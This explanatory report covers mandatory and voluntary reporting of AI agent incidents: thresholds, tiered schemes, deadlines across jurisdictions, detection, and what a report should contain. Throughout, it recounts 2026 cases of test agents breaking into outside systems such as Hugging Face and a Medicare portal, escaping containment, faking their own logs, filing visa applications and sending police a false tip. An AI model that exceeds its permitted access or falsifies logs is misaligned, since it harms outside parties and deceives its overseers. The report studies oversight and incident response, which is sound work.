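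Internal use matters because developers often run their most capable models in-house first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. A rule that applied only after release would exempt these models when the public knows least about them.

According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 does require large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But these assessments need not list anything that went wrong. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

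A lack of reports is also hard to interpret when the reporting threshold is high. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean other developers had none. Incidents involving models from Meta and Google have since become public. Even OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened, though its leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill.

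### The case for a high threshold

Every report takes time to read. Anthropic found intrusions into three organisations when it reviewed about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. If 1 run in 100 had also involved a near miss, and the law had required a separate report on each, Anthropic would have filed about 1,410 near-miss reports. An analyst who spent two hours on each would need about a year and a half to read them, and could easily be near the end before reaching the three intrusions.

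Because of this problem, the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It describes how a developer might informally brief a government agency on a new capability or early test results. But a developer can choose not to, so the free-rider problem applies to these briefings too.

A wide threshold also encourages defensive filing, in which a company reports an event mainly to protect itself. O'Melveny gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. If a report costs $2,000 to prepare and the state is certain to discover the event, a company facing that penalty and trying to minimise its expected costs will file whenever it sees more than a 1 in 500 chance that the event is reportable. Most of its reports could be about events that nobody needed to know about.

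But if the state has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering the event, the company would save money by not filing, even if it knew the event was reportable. A low threshold could therefore produce too many reports of events that outsiders can see and too few reports of events inside the developer's own systems, which are the events GovAI most wants to include. A lower threshold would also need some way to check what happens inside those systems.

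Companies also need a definition precise enough to apply as soon as an incident happens. The federal definition of a near miss would be hard to use as a legal trigger, because almost any mistake is "reasonably foreseeable" to someone. For example, an engineer might reasonably ask whether every attempt by an AI agent to access a system it is locked out of counts as a near miss.

Counting the safeguards that failed would be more precise. In the earlier example of the shop's three safeguards, the agent failed to stop itself in 1,000 of every 10,000 runs, and the monitoring program also failed in 50 of those. The shop would file at least 1,000 reports if it had to report every run in which any safeguard failed, but about 50 if it had to report only the runs in which a single safeguard was left. Those would be the runs that came closest to an accident.

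Under this rule, a company with only one safeguard would file reports constantly, which may be fair, but a company could also divide one safeguard into three and report much less. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a separate safeguard, and two checks that read the same log should probably count as one.

Duplicate reports add to the load. A single event may trigger duties under several EU laws. A&O Shearman describes provisions in the AI Act that are meant to limit this overlap and the resulting "reporting fatigue". An AI office that broadens what must be reported should therefore check who already receives the same information.

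### Tiered thresholds

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all reports alike. A two-line notice takes little time to write or read, so the threshold for requiring one can be low, while the threshold for a full investigation needs to be high. Arnold and Llerena suggest that wide categories suit light requirements, and that legislators could keep today's narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. Wei and Heim also consider how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

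The EU already has something similar in its Code of Practice. Hennis points out that near misses appear nowhere in the AI Act but three times in the Code. Companies that sign the Code must use information about near misses when they identify risks, and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but they have to report only serious incidents. The weakness is that near misses stay with the company, so other developers may never hear of them.

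GovAI's recommendations also imply tiers, since it wants mandatory reports to include near misses but independent investigations only for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. A scheme that combined these ideas might look like this:

| Trigger | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard fails, but another stops the agent inside the developer's systems | Logs it and sends a periodic summary, grouped by fault | An agent gets past one barrier in a test environment and the next one holds |
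| An agent acts on an outside system without permission, or someone steals model weights, whether or not there is harm | Sends a short notice, then more detail if the office asks | The visa applications |
| Serious harm, or an event that could readily have caused it | Sends a full report and accepts an independent investigation | The Hugging Face intrusion |

Grouping near misses by fault would reduce the load. If the 1,410 near misses came from 12 faults, the summary would have 12 entries, each with a count. The office could still see whether a fault had become more common.

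The middle trigger does most to fix the present gap, because a developer can apply it without deciding whether the model was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe has increased. The developer only has to establish whose system the agent acted on and whether anyone had allowed the action. Some reported cases would still be trivial, such as an agent submitting a harmless comment form, but a short notice would take only a few minutes.

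One problem with tiers is that the developer grades its own incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set severity criteria before an incident occurs, which should make it harder to adjust the grade afterwards. But without common scores, two developers could still grade the same event differently.

The office could also check a sample of the log entries behind the summaries. If a developer had wrongly put 5 per cent of its 1,410 entries in the lowest tier, a random check of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had misgraded only three, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch careless grading, but it would probably miss a few serious incidents that a developer had hidden. To find those, the office would have to rely on other sources, such as the companies that the agents broke into and the developer's own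 staff.

The boundaries between tiers will need to change as people learn more. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have a narrow power to adjust the scope of reporting by regulation, partly because a type of event becomes less informative once everyone understands it. For example, the first case of an agent using a live website in place of a broken practice page should get its own notice, but a line in the summary should be enough for the hundredth, unless the developer had promised that it could no longer happen.

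## Who must report, to whom and how fast

Once a developer has decided that an event is reportable, it has to find out which authority should receive the report and how soon. The answer depends on where the model is in use, how much computing went into training it, and whether anyone is still in danger. In early December 2026 these were the main channels:

| Channel | Who files | Who receives | Deadline | What follows | Penalty for silence |
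|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Questions, tests of the model, orders to correct it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The supplier investigates; the authority can restrict or recall the system | Set by national law |
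| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Review by the office; a yearly anonymised summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | DIGIT, a new agency, in New York; state authorities in Illinois | 72 hours | In New York, DIGIT monitors incidents and enforces the law | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
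| US federal task force | AI developers | Federal officials, by a process still in design | "Immediately" | Not settled | Unspecified |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | None; sharing is continuous | Members use the information for safety work | None |
| SAFE (proposed) | Participating organisations | A neutral body | "Timely" | Shared lessons and guidance | None |

Of these, only Article 55 and SB 53 currently impose legal duties. The New York and Illinois laws take effect within weeks. The others are postponed, voluntary, or demands without a clear legal basis.

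### The European Union

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, without undue delay. The Act does not turn that phrase into a number of days. The Code of Practice does so for the developers that have signed it, and its deadlines run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

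- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Developers have more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because it can take a while to establish that a model contributed to a death, and because other people can still act on a failing grid. The first report may be short. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that has not signed the Code has to comply in some other way, and its only time limit is to report without "undue delay".

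For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover rather than €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI in a medical device. Reports go to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident happened. The supplier may send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. A deployer that notices a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier and then the authority.

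None of this has much practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it seems to have almost nothing to apply to until the EU's classification of high-risk systems takes effect.

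### Has the EU opened an investigation?

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler found the office very cooperative before August and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to be ready.

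The EU had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December, though accounts differ on what the office had done. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over the agents that hacked outside organisations, and Fischer and Presta write that the office opened an investigation. The EU was investigating in the everyday sense that officials were asking questions. In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

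Each company has answered two requests, and the last replies arrived on 24 November, according to a Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. The second request asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the company had changed its risk assessments. The Commission would not publish the number of incidents.

If the Commission opens a formal case, it may not be about reporting. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment, which might avoid the Act's exemption for research. A Commission official quoted by 黃 argued instead that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, and Hugging Face has European customers. Other developers would not learn from either argument what they risk by reporting late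 or not at all.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer could therefore have to report to the AI Office about a model that SB 53 does not cover. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours and must tell an authority suited to deal with the danger, such as the police.

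The attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report only from large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no civil penalty under the act for ignoring it. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the developer would probably lose more from the damage to its reputation.

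California may soon require more. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law and to work out how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as that summer's hackings (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require companies to have a tested way of shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The shutdown power would let the state act on an urgent report. The legislature would still have to pass these changes, perhaps in the special session that Newsom has floated.

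New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours for the same kinds of incident. For a developer that operates in all three states, the shorter deadline will in practice replace California's 15 days, because a developer that has already reported to New York has little to gain by delaying its report to California.

### The federal government

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The White House has demanded reports anyway. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that on 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Within a week, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the task force told developers to disclose their models' incidents "immediately" and repair any damage without delay, according to Hoefer.

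This lacks most of the parts of a rule. It doesn't specify which incidents count, how many hours "immediately" allows, or what would happen if a developer stayed silent. The task force did warn that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", in a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The details are supposed to follow. Hoefer recounts that at its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. If the 120-day deadline applies to this work too, developers should know more by about mid-February 2027. Meanwhile, the tone has softened. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent, reports that in November the task force urged federal agencies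 to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports. An incentive probably suits the government better than a threat, since it is hard to punish companies for not reporting when no rule requires them to.

Two other federal measures are openly voluntary. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits but is not legally binding. The federal guidance on control incidents encourages developers to brief NIST and the National Security Agency.

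A bill in Congress would turn the request into a duty. Six members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

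However, the bill would require the report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Any other contents would depend on later regulations, and the office receiving the report would have no power to demand documents.

The bill would also displace the reporting duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, giving developers one American deadline instead of several. However, the bill does not make its ban on state duties depend on the federal duty. If a court struck down the federal duty, the ban could survive, and nobody in the United States would have to report anything under an AI law. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

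### China, Japan and Australia

China has the shortest deadlines, but it wrote them for cybersecurity incidents in general. A 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis described draft rules that gave operators one hour to report any incident in the top three of four severity grades. These included incidents that interrupted water or electricity for more than 100,000 people or caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $694,000). The final rules, which took effect in November 2025, keep the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and give most other network operators four hours. If an AI agent caused such an outage, these rules would apply because of the damage, regardless of what the model was doing. China's rules on generative AI separately require companies to report illegal content.

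China has less in place for catastrophic AI risks in particular. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to maintain safety policies and evaluate their models for catastrophic risk. They argue that these policies would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing four-phase framework for emergencies.

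Japan relies on guidance. A guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and asks organisations to judge their AI systems by how well they can observe and contain them. It focuses on how organisations respond to incidents internally, and warns that a company that cannot tell how far a fault extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

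Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare statistics portal, is considering a duty to report. The government's proposed national standards for AI companies and data centres could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, a note by an Australian reporter (cmwlsn, 2026). The government was consulting on the proposal in September.

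### Voluntary exchanges

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information exchange, where they share ways to bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking. The Forum says it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Warning other members about an incident therefore does not notify any government, and a member must still file any reports the law requires.

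The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be open to a much wider group. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other organisations drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would analyse the reports, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish guidance, including tests and rules for detecting the same problems elsewhere. The proposal covers both open and proprietary models, and its governance is meant to stop any one company or part of the industry from controlling the findings.

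SAFE would also notify organisations affected by an incident, which no AI law in the table requires. The announcement sets no deadline for this beyond "timely". A workable timetable would probably need at least three notices: a warning as soon as someone confirms an outside system is involved, a fuller account once the developer has read its logs, and a final notice when the fault is fixed. A company that an agent broke into needs the first warning within hours, because it may have to change its passwords before anyone knows why the agent broke in.

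Apart from Nvidia, which is better known for its chips, the announcement names no frontier developer among the drafters. That could help SAFE to be neutral, but SAFE needs the developers to join because they have most of the logs.

### Who should receive the report

The channels send reports to four kinds of recipient, and each is good at something different.

A regulator such as the AI Office can demand more information and order a company to fix the problem. It can also fine the company that sent the report, which makes the company careful about what it writes. An emergency agency such as California's is used to handling urgent calls and coordinating police, hospitals and utilities, but is less likely to have staff who can judge whether a model faked its logs. A security agency may have that expertise and can check whether a foreign government was involved, but it tends to keep secrets,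 so other developers may never learn from the incident. A neutral body is the easiest to trust with embarrassing details, but it cannot force anyone to act.

Ortega, who is mainly concerned with national security, would require developers to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate an emergency response to contain the harm if necessary, and could then obtain the information it needed to find the cause. It is sensible to judge any recipient of urgent reports by whether it can respond quickly, since a 24-hour deadline achieves little if nobody there can act on a report at night. The Frontier Model Forum makes the compatible suggestion of building incident response on institutions that are already good at it.

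The order in which a developer notifies agencies can also affect its legal protection. Schlangen (2026), in *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports*, points out that under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, protection for a report depends largely on what it describes and which agency receives it first. The federal guidance on briefing NIST and the National Security Agency does not explain how these conditions apply, so a developer that follows it promptly could lose protection that a slower, better-advised competitor would keep. Schlangen wants the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to publish worked examples involving AI agents, which would be an inexpensive remedy.

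For the most urgent incidents, a single contact point that is always staffed and forwards reports seems better than asking a developer to choose among agencies. An emergency or security agency could run it. The regulator could receive the formal report a few days later, and a neutral body could receive the lessons. The contact point would cost money to run and would need enough technical staff to know which reports to forward.

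The recipient also has to be in the right country. When OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have cut a month's delay to three days, but only if the breach was reportable, and even then the report would have gone to New York. OpenAI emailed a general public inbox in Australia, which suggests that it either did not know of a better address or did not look for one. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that reporting and escalation rules vary so widely between jurisdictions that they leave gaps, and that governments need to hear early enough to coordinate. A published list with one contact in each country would be a modest start.

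### One event, several deadlines

Suppose a frontier developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of an agent, which has disrupted treatment at hospitals in California and France. One patient has died and others are in danger. If the model is also in use in New York and Illinois, the developer's calendar might look like this:

| Due | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
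| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Notice of imminent danger under SB 53 | Police or another suitable authority |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Reports under the RAISE Act and SB 315 | New York and Illinois |
| Thursday 11 March | First report of a death under the EU's Code | AI Office |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| At least every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolving the incident | Updates and final report under the Code | AI Office |

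If the disruption to the French hospital counted as serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would be 3 March instead of 11 March. The developer may not know by 3 March whether the damage is irreversible, so the safe course is to assume that it is. If the agent exposed patients' data, the hospital would generally have its own duty under European data protection law to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, and it may need facts from the developer to do so.

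The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This is a good reason not to ask for too much in the first report, because a developer that must explain the cause within three days will either guess or assign its best engineers to paperwork while the agent is still running. A first report can still be fast if it only has to say something like "Our agent has been in your scheduling system since Sunday, and we have not yet stopped it", which takes a minute to write and needs no analysis. The EU's sequence of first report, updates and final report handles this fairly well, and American legislators could copy it.

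The overlap is easier to reduce than it looks from the table, since most recipients want the same basic facts. Governments could agree on one short form for the first notice and let the developer send it to all of them. SB 53 already allows something similar, because the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A finished federal process might qualify, though a voluntary request to disclose "immediately" probably would not.

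Developers should not wait for this. A company can write the calendar above in advance, with names and telephone numbers, and practise using it. Under the federal guidance, organisations should run drills for reporting as well as for stopping an agent.

### Open models and small deployers

All the American laws in the table, and Article 55, place the duty to report on a model's developer. This works if the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see what happens, but not for open-weight models, which run on other people's computers. Suppose 1,000 businesses run the same downloaded model, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious incident in a year. There would be about ten incidents that the developer can't see and that the businesses don't have to report under those laws.

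Downloaded models can do serious damage. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face intrusion. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would learn of it from the news and the person responsible would be unlikely to report it, so the first useful reports would have to come from the victims.

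Training compute is also a poor guide to how much harm a deployed agent can do. A small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, many for finance and business operations.

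Applying a 72-hour duty to everyone who uses these tools would be a mistake. The online shop would need a lawyer to find out whether a $40 payment was reportable, and a regulator could receive thousands of such reports. A better approach would limit the duty to deployers whose agents can cause serious harm and give everyone else an easy way to report voluntarily. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. The EU has also begun to make voluntary reporting easier. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

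Someone must also be responsible for passing reports along the chain. The shop may have bought its agent from a software firm that adapted another company's model, and each may assume that another has reported the fault. The federal guidance asks organisations that train or evaluate agents to create a channel for receiving reports, including those from affected third parties. For now, the shop should probably report the fault to the firm that sold it the agent, ask who developed the model, and send the developer a copy.

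## Detecting an incident and writing the report

Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company can't miss these deadlines for incidents it doesn't discover. Once someone notices an incident, the company rates it, saves the evidence, warns the people affected, and writes a short report quickly and a longer one later.

### Noticing

The shop's bookkeeper noticed the 40 dollar payment because it appeared on a bank statement. A developer may run millions of agent tasks in a month, and when an agent misbehaves, the only trace is often in a log that nobody has read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026.

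Two of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are about detection. They are to monitor agents for unexpected activity, and to check that the monitors work and that nobody can interfere with them. Hale (2026) says in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agent that entered the Medicare portal and the models in Anthropic's three intrusions all lacked the usual safeguards.

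False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting incidents. Suppose a developer runs a million tasks a month and ten of them go wrong. Its monitoring program catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person will spend the whole month on them.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson notes that the federal guidance warns against relying on AI alone.

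A company can measure how good its monitor is by planting fake incidents in the logs. If it plants 40 and the monitor finds 30, the monitor is probably missing about a quarter of the real incidents that resemble them. But this test can't measure how well the monitor finds kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant.

### Anthropic's search of its own logs

A company can also search its existing logs for incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff found suspicious transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) on the first day and identified all three intrusions on the second. The intrusions involved only six of the 141,006 runs.

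To finish quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent do the searching, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. They then found a fourth intrusion, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 1 in 52. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the four known intrusions again and nothing else as severe.

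Hardly any other developer could search on this scale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. But a search mostly finds what its designers had in mind. Anthropic's model had sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic published the result of its search on 9 September but did not detect the tip until later that month. A scan for break-ins could easily miss an agent that filled in a public form.

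### Rating the event and saving the evidence

The person who notices an event has to decide how serious it is, often without knowing much. The criteria should already exist, and NIST, NSA and CISA suggest that they may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. A small firm could start with three questions:

- Is the agent still running?
- Has it affected anything that belongs to someone else?
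- Can anyone undo the effect?

For the shop's payment, the answers are no, yes and yes, so the engineer can tell the manager the same day without waking anyone. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the company should assume the worst plausible answer until it finds out, because it can lower a rating the next morning but can't recover two weeks lost to a rating that was too low.

A developer and an affected party may also rate the same event differently. Anthropic described the real-world impact of its models' form submissions and similar actions as minimal, but the Philadelphia police, who had received a false lead about a murder, were more concerned.

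The next task is to save the logs before anyone changes the system. According to Hoefer's summary, the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to end each entry with a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 500, its code changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 501's code. An intruder who could rewrite every later entry might still go undetected, so the company should also keep a copy that the agent cannot alter. This precaution is worthwhile because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs during the Hugging Face intrusion.

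Companies also need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 60 days, the record of the Philadelphia tip would have disappeared in mid-September, shortly before anyone looked for it. If it had deleted them after six months, the record of the January intrusion would have been gone by August.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends recording the prompt, the context and any documents the system looked up for each output. For agents, it also recommends inspecting the messages that pass between the system's components. In one of its invented examples, an automated warehouse line ships unordered goods at night. One company blames unexpected commands, and another insists its system worked normally. Without adequate records, they never find the cause, and the managers go back to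 manual work.

In that example, an attacker had hidden an instruction in a report that the agent read, so the US agencies would not treat the event as primarily a control incident. A company without the right logs may therefore be unable to tell what kind of incident it has had or why it happened. NIST still lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work, so companies must settle many of the details themselves.

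### What the report should contain

A good report lets a stranger work out what happened and whether it could happen to them. The OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025, which covers AI of every kind, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected, the model and its task. For agents, Ezell and colleagues also want activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used.

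Anthropic's July report shows why an incident report should include the instructions given to the model. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and was given no limits on where it could search. Without these details, the events would look like simple disobedience, and readers would not see that the set-up was partly to blame.

An incident report should distinguish between what the agent was meant to be able to do and what it could actually do. In Anthropic's tests, the models had a live internet connection that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about. The report also has to mention any safeguards that were switched off. Anthropic disclosed that the models ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse of its public models.

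A report should quantify harm where possible. In the worst of the three intrusions, for example, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The writers should also admit what they don't know. Anthropic wrote that the July report reflected its current understanding, and corrected the name of a test a few days later.

The shop's reports on the 40 dollar payment might look like the table below. The manager sends the first notice to the supplier and the agent's vendor on the same day, and the full report to the vendor a week later.

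| | First notice, Tuesday 1 December | Full report, Tuesday 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | At 10:12 our test agent paid a supplier 40 dollars that nobody had ordered | The bookkeeper saw the charge at 10:31, the engineer stopped the agent at 10:40, and the bank reversed the payment at 11:05 |
| Model version | We don't know yet; the agent is your website tester | Version 4.1, in use here since 16 November |
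| Instructions | "Test the payment form before tonight's update" | The same; the standing instructions did not mention real cards |
| Tools and permissions | A web browser and access to our live site | Also a working company card, in the test set-up since August |
| Activity log | We have saved it but not read all of it | Attached; at step 41 the agent wrote that it was on a test page |
| Safeguards | Nothing stopped the payment | The card had no spending limit, and nobody had to approve payments |
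| Harm | 40 dollars, which the bank has returned | The supplier held our 40 dollars for 53 minutes; we found no similar payment in the last three months |
| Cause | Unknown | The agent probably mistook the live page for a test page; with a dummy card, it paid in 22 of 1,000 repeat runs |
| Fix | We have stopped the agent | We have replaced the card with a dummy one |
| Contact | The manager's name and telephone number | The same |

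The first notice takes about five minutes to write and leaves several questions open, but from it the supplier knows to expect a payment to disappear, and the vendor can ask whether other customers have had the same trouble. The full report is more useful for preventing a repeat. From it the vendor can see that the agent confuses live pages with test pages, and can compare the 22 payments in 1,000 runs with the next version's figure.

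### The three intervals

Hoefer points out that an incident sets off at least three clocks. One way to separate them is to measure the time from the event to its detection, from detection to notice, and from notice to publication. Here "notice" means telling the organisation that the agent affected. Three of 2026's cases have dates that are good enough to measure:

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
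|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | About three months for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | About ten weeks | One to two weeks | 2 days |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |

Legal deadlines mostly affect the middle interval, so they could have helped more in the Medicare case than in Philadelphia. A company needs better monitoring to shorten the first interval. The third depends largely on what the affected party wants and whether publication would expose an unfixed weakness.

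### The false tip in Philadelphia

The tip reached the police on 18 July through a website about unsolved murders (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). A detective would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

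Anthropic notified Philadelphia police on 7 October about a false homicide tip from its AI and planned to publish a report on what had happened, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police announced the incident two days later. The tip does not seem to have diverted officers from other work, but a more detailed one could have led them to pursue an innocent person.

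The main failure was that a model under test could submit a form to a police force without anyone at Anthropic noticing for ten weeks. An alert whenever a test agent submits a form on an outside website would be a fairly easy remedy. It would produce some false alarms, but far fewer than an alert for every page an agent visits.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic published its account on 9 October, more than four months after the May application.

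Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If someone had noticed the May application and made that change in June, the other 19 applications would probably not have happened. The May application looked trivial, and the State Department might reasonably have ignored it, but for Anthropic it was the most valuable of the 20 because it came three months before the rest.

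### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government. (The prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still 18 June in the United States.)

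OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

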